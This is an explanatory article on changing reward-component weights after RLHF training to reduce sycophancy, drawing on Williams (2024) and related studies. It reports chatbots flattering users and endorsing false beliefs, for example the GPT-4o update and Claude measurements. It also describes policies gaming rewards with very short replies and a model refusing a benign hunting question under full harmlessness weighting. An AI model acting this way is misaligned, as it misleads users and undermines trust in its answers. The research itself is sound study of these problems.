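# Changing Reward Weights After Training to Steer a Model Without New Feedback

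## What does changing reward weights after training mean?

Developers usually finish a chatbot by training it on feedback. People, or other AI models, judge its answers, and the training makes the kinds of answers they rate higher more likely. Each answer often gets several scores, such as one for helpfulness and another for factual accuracy. The developer multiplies each score by a number, called its reward weight, and adds up the results. Re-weighting means changing those numbers once the scores exist, without collecting new feedback. The aim is usually to reduce an unwanted trait at low cost. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) proposed this for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter their users.

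### From feedback to a trained policy

A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. This makes it a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response or action. Before any feedback comes in, developers train the model on a huge body of text and then on examples of good answers. The resulting model is called the reference policy, and it can already hold a conversation.

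Feedback mostly comes as comparisons between responses. In *Lecture 1* of his course on the subject, Nathan Lambert gives a typical pair of one-sentence answers to the question of why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering, and the other trails off into "it's basically just physics". An annotator, human or AI, picks the first. A preference model (called a "reward model" in most of the literature) learns from many such choices to give any response a score. The probability that response A beats response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds, a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being picked, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the preference model's parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

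The next step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. No annotator has seen these new responses, so the preference model has to extrapolate, and it becomes less reliable the further the policy moves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe how true quality usually rises at first, roughly with the square root of the distance from the reference policy, then stalls or falls past some point while the preference model's score keeps climbing. They also derive how far it makes sense to move the policy, a distance that grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the preference model.

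Hence the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another: sample responses from the trained policy, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each is under that policy than under the reference. It is zero when the two agree. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic paper, defines the total reward as the preference model's score minus a constant times this divergence. With such a penalty the ideal policy has an exact form, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives:

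new probability of a response ∝ reference probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β is the optimisation strength, meaning how strongly the reward pulls the policy away from the reference. (Lambert uses β for the penalty coefficient, which is the inverse.) A large β concentrates the policy on the top-scoring responses, and β = 0 returns the reference unchanged. Lambert notes that several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty, and that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned ones. A program can hardly verify sycophancy, so distance from the reference is still a concern for the traits that matter here.

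### Several scores in place of one

With n reward components, each a separately learned or separately defined score, the total reward is the weighted sum

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where r₁ to rₙ are the component scores and w₁ to wₙ their weights. The technical name is linear scalarization. R is itself just a single number for each response, so at any one setting of the weights a sufficiently good single preference model could do the same job. The advantage of the components appears when somebody wants a different setting. If annotators had a soft spot for flattery, a single preference model has absorbed it along with everything else they liked, spread over millions of parameters, and there is nothing to turn down. With a separate score for factuality or for sycophancy, there is at least a number to change.

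The priorities among reward components depend only on the ratios between their weights. The overall size of the weights has a different effect, as an invented example shows. A user with flu writes that antibiotics will cure it and asks which one to request. Response A agrees and names a drug, while response B kindly explains that antibiotics do not work on viruses. A pleasantness component scores A at 2 and B at 1, and a factuality component scores A at 0 and B at 2. The reference policy makes the two responses equally likely, and β is 1.

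| Weights (pleasantness, factuality) | Total for A | Total for B | Probability of A, the false agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 | 62% |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 27% |
| 2 and 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 73% |

Raising the weight on factuality alone reverses the preference. Doubling both original weights keeps the preference and makes it stronger, exactly as doubling β would. Scaling all the weights up by the same factor therefore changes only the optimisation strength.

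To keep the two apart, many researchers make the weights sum to one and use β to set the scale, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) do in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. But cutting one weight then automatically raises all the others. In some procedures, the scale has no effect. GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, takes each response's reward, subtracts the mean for a group of responses to the same prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a factor common to all the weights cancels (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *GDPO*).

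### Four things "after training" can mean

Changing reward weights "after training" can mean changing them after training the reward components or after training the policy.

In the most literal case, the developer keeps the finished reward components, changes their weights, and reruns reinforcement learning from the reference policy. Each new setting needs its own run. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model at eleven different weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness, which took 101.94 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or a little over nine hours per weighting. Zhou and colleagues found a way to do this without reinforcement learning for about a third of the computation, though it still needs one run per setting. By comparison, a smaller contract for new human feedback costs about $500,000 and typically takes six weeks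 to deliver, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The saving is therefore very large for a small model, but it is smaller for larger models and when the original feedback came from an AI model.

A rerun with new weights also may not produce the intended balance between objectives. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, the policy often maximises the easy one, and even large differences in weight may not prevent this.

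Alternatively, the policy stays unchanged and the new weights apply only during generation. The simplest method is best-of-N, which draws N responses, scores each with the re-weighted sum, and returns the highest-scoring one. Lambert stresses that this does not modify the underlying model, but it can only choose among responses the policy produced. If all N replies to the flu patient recommend antibiotics, no choice of weights will make best-of-N return the correction. Other methods apply the weights as the model writes the response. *MATO* (2026), for instance, describes mixing next-word scores in proportion to the target weights.

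A developer who expects to use several weight settings can first train a few policies, typically one per reward component, and combine them later. Parameter merging does this by averaging the policies' parameters in proportion to the new weights, provided the policies share an architecture and a starting point. Lee and colleagues report 18.53 GPU hours for the two policies this needs. Each setting in between then takes almost no further compute, but the merged policy only approximates one trained for that setting.

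Lee and colleagues favour a weight-conditioned policy, a single model that takes the weights as part of its input. They put the weights in the prompt, in phrases such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed deer, ducks, elk and others if all the weight was on helpfulness. At equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, about the same as one of the eleven separate runs.

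| What happens to the policy | What the developer reuses | What new weights require | What the developer saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training starts again from the reference | Comparisons, components, reference policy | A full training run | New feedback |
| The finished policy stays; weights act during generation | Components and finished policy | Extra sampling or scoring for every response | New feedback and new training |
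| Policies trained at some weights combine for others | Those policies | An average of their parameters, or a mixture of their outputs | New feedback, and further training once the first policies exist |
| One policy accepts any weights | That policy | A changed input | New feedback, and further training once the policy exists |

All four approaches avoid new feedback, but only some avoid new training. Someone with a single ordinary policy that turns out to flatter its users after training can choose only between the first two rows, because the others require preparation beforehand.

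Doing without new feedback also has a less visible drawback. Lambert's book reports that comparisons work best when the responses come from the current model or a closely related one. New weights push the policy toward responses unlike those that annotators compared, and no new comparisons correct the reward components on those responses.

### The trait, the metric and the front

Lambert defines sycophancy as over-agreeing with users' stated beliefs or flattering them, "even when it reduces truthfulness". Agreeing with a user who is right does not count. For the flu patient's chatbot, the unwanted trait is how often it agrees with false beliefs, which should be measured from its actual replies rather than from the score of a component called "sycophancy". That score is one preference model's estimate, and if the estimate is off, training against it can lower the score without changing the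 behaviour.

Anthropic measured sycophancy in conversations where people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. According to the 2026 passage that Simon Willison quotes, an automatic classifier checked whether Claude would push back, hold its position when challenged and give praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of all the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A test set with few conversations on those two topics would have made the problem look small.

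The training metric is the measure used to fit or tune the original weights. Often it is agreement with a preference dataset, meaning how often the weighted sum is highest for the response annotators chose. Suppose annotators tended to choose the agreeable answer in pairs like the antibiotics one. Weights that favour the correction will then agree with annotators less often, so the metric will fall even though the chatbot has improved. A drop in the training metric is therefore weak evidence that the new weights made the chatbot worse.

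A good score is also weak evidence of safety. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In effect, OpenAI had accidentally re-weighted the rewards in the wrong direction. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after starting the rollout.

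When components conflict, the best available compromises form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where no change can improve one component without worsening another. Suppose three versions of the chatbot average 8, 6 and 5 on pleasantness, and 4, 7 and 6 on factuality. The third is not on the front, because the second beats it on both. Weights are one way to choose between the first, which is more pleasant, and the second, which is more factual. The size of the trade-off varies. On a summarisation task, Lee and colleagues found that their two components scored responses almost independently, so there was little trade-off between them.

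If training fully succeeds, maximizing a weighted sum with every weight above zero always produces a policy on the front. Lee and colleagues point out that the guarantee is weaker when a weight is exactly zero, because the policy might then be able to improve on the ignored component without doing worse on the others. This matters when trying to fix sycophancy by zeroing a weight that had rewarded it, because a zero weight removes the reward without adding a penalty. The front is also defined by component scores, so a chatbot can be on it and still send the flu patient for antibiotics if the factuality component doesn't penalize the mistake.

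Before changing a weight, a developer would therefore want to know how its present value was chosen and whether the data behind it already favoured the unwanted trait. They would also want to check that the component tracks the trait in this policy's own replies, including the kind of replies the new weights will produce. They would need to estimate how far the training metric will drop, and whether that drop would reflect worse answers or only less agreement with flawed annotators. The choice of method depends partly on whether they can afford another training run or have to work with the finished policy. They would also want to know what else changes with the weight, including whether the optimisation strength does. Since no new feedback is coming in, they would need a measurement independent of the component to show whether the change had failed.

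## Where do the components and their first weights come from?

In the system that Williams built in 2024, an AI model supplied the judgements behind each component, and people's choices between responses determined the weights. The resulting weights made a component meant to discourage sycophancy reward it instead.

### One principle at a time

Williams began with a base model trained on example conversations from a public dataset. This reference policy generated pairs of responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons for its early helpful and harmless assistant. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo then compared the two responses on each principle separately, with instructions to judge "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". The false reply to the flu patient could therefore be preferred for empathy but not for factuality.

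The paper speaks of 12 principles but lists 13: helpfulness, ethicality, factuality, toxicity, sycophancy, empathy, relevance, context, bias, understandability, repetitiveness, detail and conciseness.

Williams trained one preference model per principle on GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts. Most were low-rank adaptations (LoRAs), small sets of extra parameters attached to an existing model. In tests with GPT-2, they did as well as full preference models, and during reinforcement learning they used no more graphics memory than the usual single preference model.

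The job is split up because a narrow question should be easier to judge and to learn. Consistent with this, the preference models were generally much more accurate on single principles than on people's overall choices, although the best and worst principles differed by about ten percentage points for GPT-2-medium. High accuracy here means only that a component reproduces GPT-3.5-Turbo's opinion of what is sycophantic or factual.

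The weights came from a logistic regression on a human preference dataset. For each pair of responses, the regression multiplies the difference between their scores on each component by a weight and adds up the results. The curve σ turns that total into a probability. The fitting works as it does for a preference model, but with about a dozen numbers to find instead of millions.

A fitted weight can be negative. Suppose the two responses in each pair tie on every component except sycophancy, where the less sycophantic one scores one point higher. If people choose the less sycophantic response 55% of the time, the fitted weight is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If they choose it 45% of the time, the weight is about −0.2.

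### The negative weight on sycophancy

Sycophancy was the only component to get a negative weight. Williams took this to mean that the responses people preferred were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected, and proposed setting the weight to zero or to a positive number.

The paper never says which way the scores run, but the interpretation and the remedy make sense only if a higher score means less sycophancy. A negative weight on "sycophancy" would then favor sycophantic answers rather than penalize them. The other weights support this reading, since toxicity and repetitiveness got no negative weights, which would be odd if high scores marked toxic or repetitive answers.

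To see the effect in the flu example, suppose the sycophancy component scores the false agreement at −1 and the correction at +1, and the other components together score the correction 0.4 higher than the false agreement. Also assume that the reference policy makes the two responses equally likely and that β is 1.

| Weight on the sycophancy component | Which response leads in total reward | Probability of the false agreement |
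|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | False agreement, by 0.2 | 55% |
| 0 | Correction, by 0.4 | 40% |
| +0.3 | Correction, by 1.0 | 27% |

The regression can't say how large a positive weight should be, since the data favour a negative one.

Strictly speaking, a regression weight describes what happens when the other components are equal. It is possible for people to prefer the more sycophantic of two otherwise similar answers even if their preferred answers are no more sycophantic on average. In this case the two readings are probably close, because Williams found that the sycophancy judgements correlated only weakly with those on the other principles. (Strongly correlated components can give misleading weights, a problem for later.)

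Williams expected the change to slightly reduce agreement with the dataset, but added that "it may increase performance on what we actually care about". The regression had expressed the annotators' bias as a single number, which a developer could then override.

### What Williams tested

The experiments tested whether splitting the reward into components produces a better chatbot. They used three sizes of GPT-2, plus Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's Llama-2-7B. For comparison, Williams trained a single preference model on AI feedback, following Anthropic's method of using general principles from a written constitution.

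On the HH-RLHF test set, the combined components predicted human choices better than the single preference model. Components built on GPT-2-medium slightly outperformed a single preference model built on Llama-2-7B, which has about twenty times as many parameters. Averaging many models could by itself produce such a gain, so Williams also trained 12 preference models on the general instructions as a control, but the discussion of results does not mention them.

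Williams then had crowdworkers compare the trained policies in conversations of about five turns. At each turn, they chose between replies from two policies or called a tie. Over 4,238 choices, they preferred, by a large margin, the Llama-2-7B policy trained on components to the one trained on a single preference model. A second Llama-2-7B policy, trained on components from the much smaller GPT-2-medium, did about as well as the single-model version.

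GPT-4-Turbo judged all the model sizes, without the option of a tie. The advantage of components was very large for GPT-2-medium and shrank as the models grew, though it was still significant for the largest. Williams warned that the method might do less for frontier models, which were already far bigger than those tested. GPT-4-Turbo may also have been a generous judge. The win rate it gave the Llama policy roughly matched the crowdworkers' wins and ties added together. Williams read this as a sign that it was a reasonable stand-in for people, but a judge that can't declare a tie would normally split the ties between the two sides.

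Williams also tried seven ways of combining the scores:

- the weighted sum, with the fitted weights;
- the lowest component score;
- a softer version of the lowest score, which also gives some influence to the others;
- the average, minus a penalty when the components disagree;
- a lower quantile, which concentrates on the worst third of the scores;
- the median;
- the Bernoulli–Nash function, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root.

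All seven beat the single preference model, and the differences among them in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on GPT-2-medium were indistinguishable from noise.

Williams does not report training a policy with the sycophancy weight changed, or measure how sycophantic any of the policies were. The proposal is based on the sign of one regression weight and on how well the preference models predict a dataset. The win rates can't show how sycophantic the policies were, because they measure which answer a judge prefers, and the regression suggested that people like some sycophancy.

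The comparison of the seven methods happens to come close to a test. Only the weighted sum includes a negative weight. The lowest score, the lower quantile, the median and (for positive scores) the Bernoulli–Nash function can never fall when a component's score rises. Unless Williams reversed the sycophancy scores first, which the paper does not mention, that component gave the policies trained with these four methods no reason to flatter. GPT-4-Turbo judged them about as good as the policy trained on the weighted sum. This is a weak hint that removing the reward for sycophancy need not make answers less popular, at least for a small model. Whether the answers became less sycophantic is unknown.

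### Prompted scores and a regression

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) fitted weights to named qualities a year before Williams did, in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*. Instead of using separate preference models, they asked a general language model to rate each response from 1 to 10 on 13 features, with one prompt per feature, and added the response's length as a fourteenth. They put all the scores on a common scale, then fitted the weights by logistic regression to 20,000 human comparisons. They did this once for HH-RLHF and once for SHP, a dataset of replies to questions posted online.

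The features' names can be confusing in the same way as Williams's "sycophancy", but here the prompts define the scores. For example, a 10 on the "biased" feature means "not biased at all".

The fitted weights depended heavily on which model did the rating. With GPT-3.5 as the rater, helpfulness got the largest weight on HH-RLHF, 0.246. With Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with three billion parameters, it got 0.037, and the largest weight went to taking the user's context into account. The weight on readability fell from 0.184 to −0.120. The human choices were the same both times, so a negative weight may reflect the rater, or the other features in the regression, as much as what people like. Williams's negative weight would be more convincing if a second AI judge had produced it too.

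Go and colleagues mainly studied over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls. To measure it, they treated an existing preference model's judgements as the truth and trained their own models on them. They then applied best-of-N, drawing up to 256 responses for each of 100 prompts. If a model resists over-optimisation, its average score and the existing model's average score should rise together as N grows. A rank correlation of 1 means that they do so perfectly. In a separate test, the AI model Claude 2 compared the best of 16 responses with a random one from the same 16.

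| Preference model | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Features rated by Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary single score | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because both models start from Flan-T5-XL. On SHP, the ordinary model's score had almost no relation to the truth as N grew, while the score built from features tracked it well. The GPT-3.5 row looks better still, but cost limited that version to 16 responses per prompt, so it was not tested under the stronger optimisation.

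Splitting the reward into features may explain less of the improvement over the ordinary preference model than it seems to. On HH-RLHF, a single prompted rating of helpfulness won 70.7% of the time, compared with 74.2% for all 14 features, a gap about the size of the standard errors. Much of the improvement probably came from prompting a language model that had already learned a good deal about helpfulness, instead of training one on 20,000 comparisons.

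A developer could change these weights as easily as Williams's, without retraining anything that produces the scores. But re-weighting can only target qualities that somebody chose to score, and the 14 features don't include sycophancy. Someone worried about flattery could raise the weight on factuality, which might help the flu patient but would do little about excessive praise for a poem.

### What people rewarded in HH-RLHF

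The best support for Williams's reading of the negative weight comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which did not build a reward. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human feedback was teaching chatbots to flatter. They asked GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features (the appendix lists 24), such as which response was more truthful, better written or more in agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature scored +1 or −1, or 0 for a tie.

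Their Bayesian logistic regression works like Williams's, except that it starts by assuming each feature probably has a small effect, and it gives a range of plausible values for each weight. It correctly predicted people's choices in 71.3% of comparisons it had not seen, while a preference model with 52 billion parameters reached about 72% on the same data. A couple of dozen named features can therefore predict these choices nearly as well as a large preference model, which is encouraging for replacing one opaque score with a list of components.

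Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of which response people chose. It stayed near the top when Sharma and colleagues left out a sixth of the data at a time or removed other features, though in some of these checks an authoritative tone mattered more. People also favored truthful responses, and no single feature shifted the chance of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

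Here a high score means more agreement, so the positive effect matches Williams's negative weight. The match is encouraging because the two projects used different AI judges and different lists of features. But the results are not fully independent, because Williams also used HH-RLHF for prompts and testing. A bias in that dataset may not appear in others. The two projects also measured slightly different things, since a response can agree with a user's preferences without being sycophantic, as when a vegetarian gets a recipe without meat.

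Preference models can learn the same bias. Anthropic trained Claude 2 using a preference model that had learned partly from these comparisons. Sharma and colleagues tested that preference model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply agreeing with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

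Yet optimising against this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat a user's mistakes. When the researchers used best-of-N on an earlier Claude model, however, it repeated mistakes less often and gave in less to users' wrong answers. Such a reward favours agreement, but it also favours other qualities, including truthfulness, which works against sycophancy. A negative weight like Williams's therefore shows what the reward favours when all else is equal, but that is not enough to predict how the policy will behave.

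### How developers build components now

These three projects used models that are now several generations old, but splitting up the reward has become a standard approach. *Taxonomy MultiObjective Alignment* (2025), a survey of 47 methods for balancing several objectives, treats it as one of the four main families of methods.

Many developers now put all the components into one model. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, ArmoRM. A language model with eight billion parameters processes the prompt and response once, and a final layer with 19 outputs, or "heads", then scores qualities such as correctness, honesty, safety and code style. The heads are trained on ratings on a scale instead of comparisons, which preserves information about how much better one response is than another.

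ArmoRM also varies its weights, using a small network that reads each prompt and sets the weights for it. Safety can therefore have a large weight for a question about weapons and a very small one for a maths problem. The network learns from ten datasets of comparisons. On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for an ordinary preference model of the same size and 89.3 for one with 340 billion parameters.

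This design makes it hard to change a weight afterwards, because there is no single number to change and a developer would have to override the network's choice for every prompt. The weights also can't go below zero, so the fitting process can't turn a component against its purpose, as it did in Williams's result, but the scores themselves can still be biased. Wang and colleagues found that most of their heads favoured long answers. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head, choosing the multiple so that the correlation with verbosity disappeared on a reference dataset. This corrected an unwanted trait after the components were trained, with no new feedback.

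Many of the ratings used to train ArmoRM follow rubrics, which are written criteria for awarding each mark. Human annotators applied one set of rubrics and GPT-4 applied another. Wang and colleagues kept two separate heads for helpfulness because the judges and the rubrics differed, so components with the same name can measure different things. Developers also use rubrics directly as rewards. An AI judge marks each new response against a list of criteria, and the points for each criterion act as its weight. The developer writes both the criteria and the points, so the first weights are a matter of judgement, and changing them means editing the rubric.

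Separate heads are limited by their training data, and detailed ratings are harder to collect than simple comparisons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained an overall preference model and a set of attribute scores separately and combined the two. On prompts unlike the training data, best-of-N with this combination did worse than with an ordinary preference model alone, because the attribute scores were weak. Training both kinds of head on one shared model solved the problem, but the overall head then did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute heads. A developer who keeps only the overall head still benefits from having trained with the components, but has no component weights left to change.

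Researchers who target sycophancy often define the reward components themselves. The reward in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) is a weighted sum of three terms, for information, prediction and correctness. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) supports using separate terms because a single learned score may rate a sycophantic answer and a correct one almost equally, which leaves reinforcement learning with nothing to learn from. That paper's reward also includes a multiplier, which changing the weights would not turn off, that cuts the total to zero for answers under 60 words because the policy could otherwise game the reward with very short replies.

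A developer who has only a single preference model may not have to start again, because *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a way to find attributes inside a finished one. The method learns to detect an attribute from the model's internal activity, finds the direction in which that activity shifts when the attribute is present, and then adjusts the final scoring layer along that direction. The size of the adjustment works much like a reward weight. The method tries different sizes and keeps the one that changes the scores most without lowering agreement with human preferences by more than a fixed amount.

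## What does a change of weights cost on the training metric?

Williams warned that correcting the sycophancy weight "slightly reduces performance as measured by our dataset". Some loss is unavoidable, because a regression picks the weights that fit its data best, and any other weights fit those data worse. But the effect of changing the weights depends on what "performance" means. Accuracy, which is how often the combined preference model picks the response people chose, usually drops a little. The total reward the policy earns under the old weights has to drop if training works perfectly. The policy's win rate, which is how often human or AI judges prefer its answers to a rival's, may rise or fall.

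### Why small changes are cheap

The regression maximises the likelihood of the data, not accuracy. This is the same as minimising the log loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the response the annotator chose. Log loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gives each response a probability of one half scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats per comparison.

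At the fitted weights the log loss is at its minimum, so its slope is zero. For a small change in one weight, only the curvature matters:

extra loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (change in weight)²

In a logistic regression, the curvature for a weight is the average of p(1 − p)d², where p is the predicted probability that one response is preferred to the other and d is the difference between their scores on that weight's component. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1.

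Suppose the fitted weight on a sycophancy component is −0.2, the score difference d has a mean of zero and a variance of one, and p(1 − p) averages 0.2 regardless of d. Setting the weight to zero then raises the loss by ½ × 0.2 × 0.2², or 0.004 nats per comparison. Flipping it to +0.2 doubles the change in weight, so the loss rises four times as much, by 0.016 nats. The whole regression would do better than a coin flip by about 0.1 nats per comparison. Zeroing the weight gives up about 4% of that improvement, and flipping it gives up about 15%.

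A weight of this size is realistic. It matches the 55% preference in the earlier regression example, and the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found in HH-RLHF was only slightly stronger.

These figures assume that the other weights stay fixed. Refitting them reduces the loss on the training metric, because correlated components partly make up for the change. With one other component and a correlation of 0.5, the figures fall by about a quarter, to 0.003 and 0.012 nats. But refitting may also bring back some of the trait. If an empathy component tends to score flattering answers highly, refitting will raise its weight to make up for the missing reward for flattery. Williams's sycophancy judgements correlated only weakly with the others, so refitting would probably have changed little there.

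Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher total reward. A small change of weight can reverse that order only where the totals were already close, and in those comparisons the original order was right only slightly more than half the time. If the differences in total reward follow a bell curve, setting the example's weight to zero reverses about 5% of the comparisons but lowers accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points. Flipping the weight's sign reverses about 11% and lowers accuracy by about 1.3 points. On a test set of 1,000 comparisons, zeroing the weight would raise accuracy by chance about 30% of the time.

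### How small is "slightly"?

Williams doesn't quantify the loss in the text. The closest evidence is an ablation that removes principles one after another, from lowest weight to highest, and plots the remaining accuracy. Sycophancy had the lowest weight, so the first step of the curve shows the accuracy lost by removing it. The text doesn't give the size of that step or mention whether the other weights were refitted. Giving sycophancy a positive weight should reduce accuracy more than removing it, but the curve doesn't include that case.

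"Lowest" here means most negative, not least important. Removing a component worsens the training metric in proportion to the square of its weight, so a weight of −0.2 matters as much as one of +0.2 on the same scale. Williams next removed principles with small positive weights, which may have worsened the metric less than removing sycophancy did.

Go and colleagues ordered their features in much the same way and reported win rates. With Flan-T5-XL as the rater, three of the 14 features had negative weights: readability, relevance and attention to the user's individual preferences. Keeping only the top ten features removed all three, along with repetitiveness. The win rate of the best of 16 responses went from 74.2% to 73.5%, and with only six features it was 75.4%. These differences are smaller than the standard errors of three to four points, so dropping the negative weights did not measurably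 lower the win rate. However, a test this noisy could have missed a loss of several points.

### Why the old reward has to fall

For a policy π, let J(π) be its average reward under the old weights, R, minus the KL penalty, KL(π‖π_ref)/β. If training on the old weights succeeds perfectly, it produces the policy with the highest possible J, called π_old here. A policy trained for new weights is just another candidate, so it can't do better. The formula for the ideal policy, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as their starting point, also gives the size of the gap:

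π_old(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(βR(y)) / Z, so R(y) = [ln(π_old(y)/π_ref(y)) + ln Z] / β

J(π) = [ln Z − KL(π‖π_old)] / β

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all responses y add up to one. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so every other policy scores lower than π_old by exactly KL(π‖π_old)/β.

In the flu example, raising the sycophancy weight from −0.3 to zero lowers the old objective by 0.044, and raising it to +0.3 lowers it by 0.162, again nearly four times as much. The drop measures only how far the policy has moved from the old one, so a move of the same size in a harmful direction would produce the same drop.

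Real training never quite reaches the optimum, so a retrained policy can score higher than its predecessor on the old objective if the earlier run stopped too soon. The old score can also rise if it leaves out the KL penalty and counts only the average reward. In the version of the flu example with weights of 1 on pleasantness and 0.25 on factuality, doubling both weights raises the average old reward from 1.81 to 1.87, because the policy chooses the higher-scoring false agreement more often. With the penalty included, the score falls from 1.78 to 1.75. A developer who looked only at the average reward would mistake stronger optimisation for an improvement.

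Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Among all policies that endorse false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does, they choose the one closest to π_old in KL divergence. By the formula above, this policy also loses the least on the old objective. A developer can obtain it by subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward on prompts where the user's belief is false, using the smallest penalty that keeps the endorsement rate from exceeding the reference policy's.

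For the flu patient, the correction lowers false agreement from 55% to the reference policy's 50% and reduces the training metric by only 0.005. It is equivalent to moving the sycophancy weight from −0.3 to −0.2, so the weight can stay negative. Matching the reference policy is a low bar, though, if that policy already flatters people. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction on a trained model, and they leave open whether sycophancy can be reduced without losing the wider benefits of training on preferences.

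### What happened with length bias

There are few measurements of how much changing the weight on sycophancy lowers the training metric, but there are more for length. Annotators often favour longer answers, much as they favour agreeable ones, and length is easy to measure. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained preference models on 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH data and tried several corrections. The simplest, a length penalty, subtracts a fixed amount per unit of length, which is the same as adding a length component with a negative weight. Their own method trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then retrains the preference model so that its scores stop following that prediction.

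The results below are for preference models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The win rates come from GPT-4's comparisons of the best of eight responses with answers from the model before preference training.

| Preference model | Accuracy, all | Accuracy where people chose the longer response | Accuracy where they chose the shorter | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.14% | 80.72% | 56.88% | 73.84% | 638 |
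| Length penalty | 70.45% | 79.76% | 59.01% | 74.54% | 620 |
| Learned correction | 69.75% | 73.60% | 65.70% | 76.39% | 543 |

The learned correction lowered accuracy by seven points where people had chosen the longer response and raised it by almost nine where they had chosen the shorter. People had chosen the longer response in 58% of the test set, so overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The win rate rose by 2.6 points. With Gemma2-9B in place of Qwen, the same correction raised both accuracy and the win rate.

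The length penalty slightly raised accuracy with both models. This doesn't conflict with the quadratic argument, which applies only to a fitted weight and to loss measured on the data used to fit it. Nobody had fitted a separate weight on length here, and the test comparisons were new. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) found a larger gain when it corrected 33 finished reward models for length. The best correction raised their RewardBench scores by 3.11 points on average.

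All these measures rely on somebody's preferences. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also tested trained policies on nine benchmarks of skills such as mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. A penalty of 0.001 per token lowered the average score from 62.8 to 61.4 for one Llama model and raised it from 55.7 to 56.5 for another. The first model's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 83.9 to 76.0, while its reading comprehension score rose from 66.5 to 78.9. A crude penalty can therefore substantially weaken some skills, and a developer who tracks only agreement with annotators may miss this. The paper's own method, which trains the reward model so that its internal activity carries no information about which response is longer, raised both averages, to 66.2 and 59.3.

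### When a lower score means a better model

Williams argues that the loss is acceptable because the dataset itself is flawed, so lower agreement with it may be an improvement. Whether this is right depends on why annotators favoured the trait.

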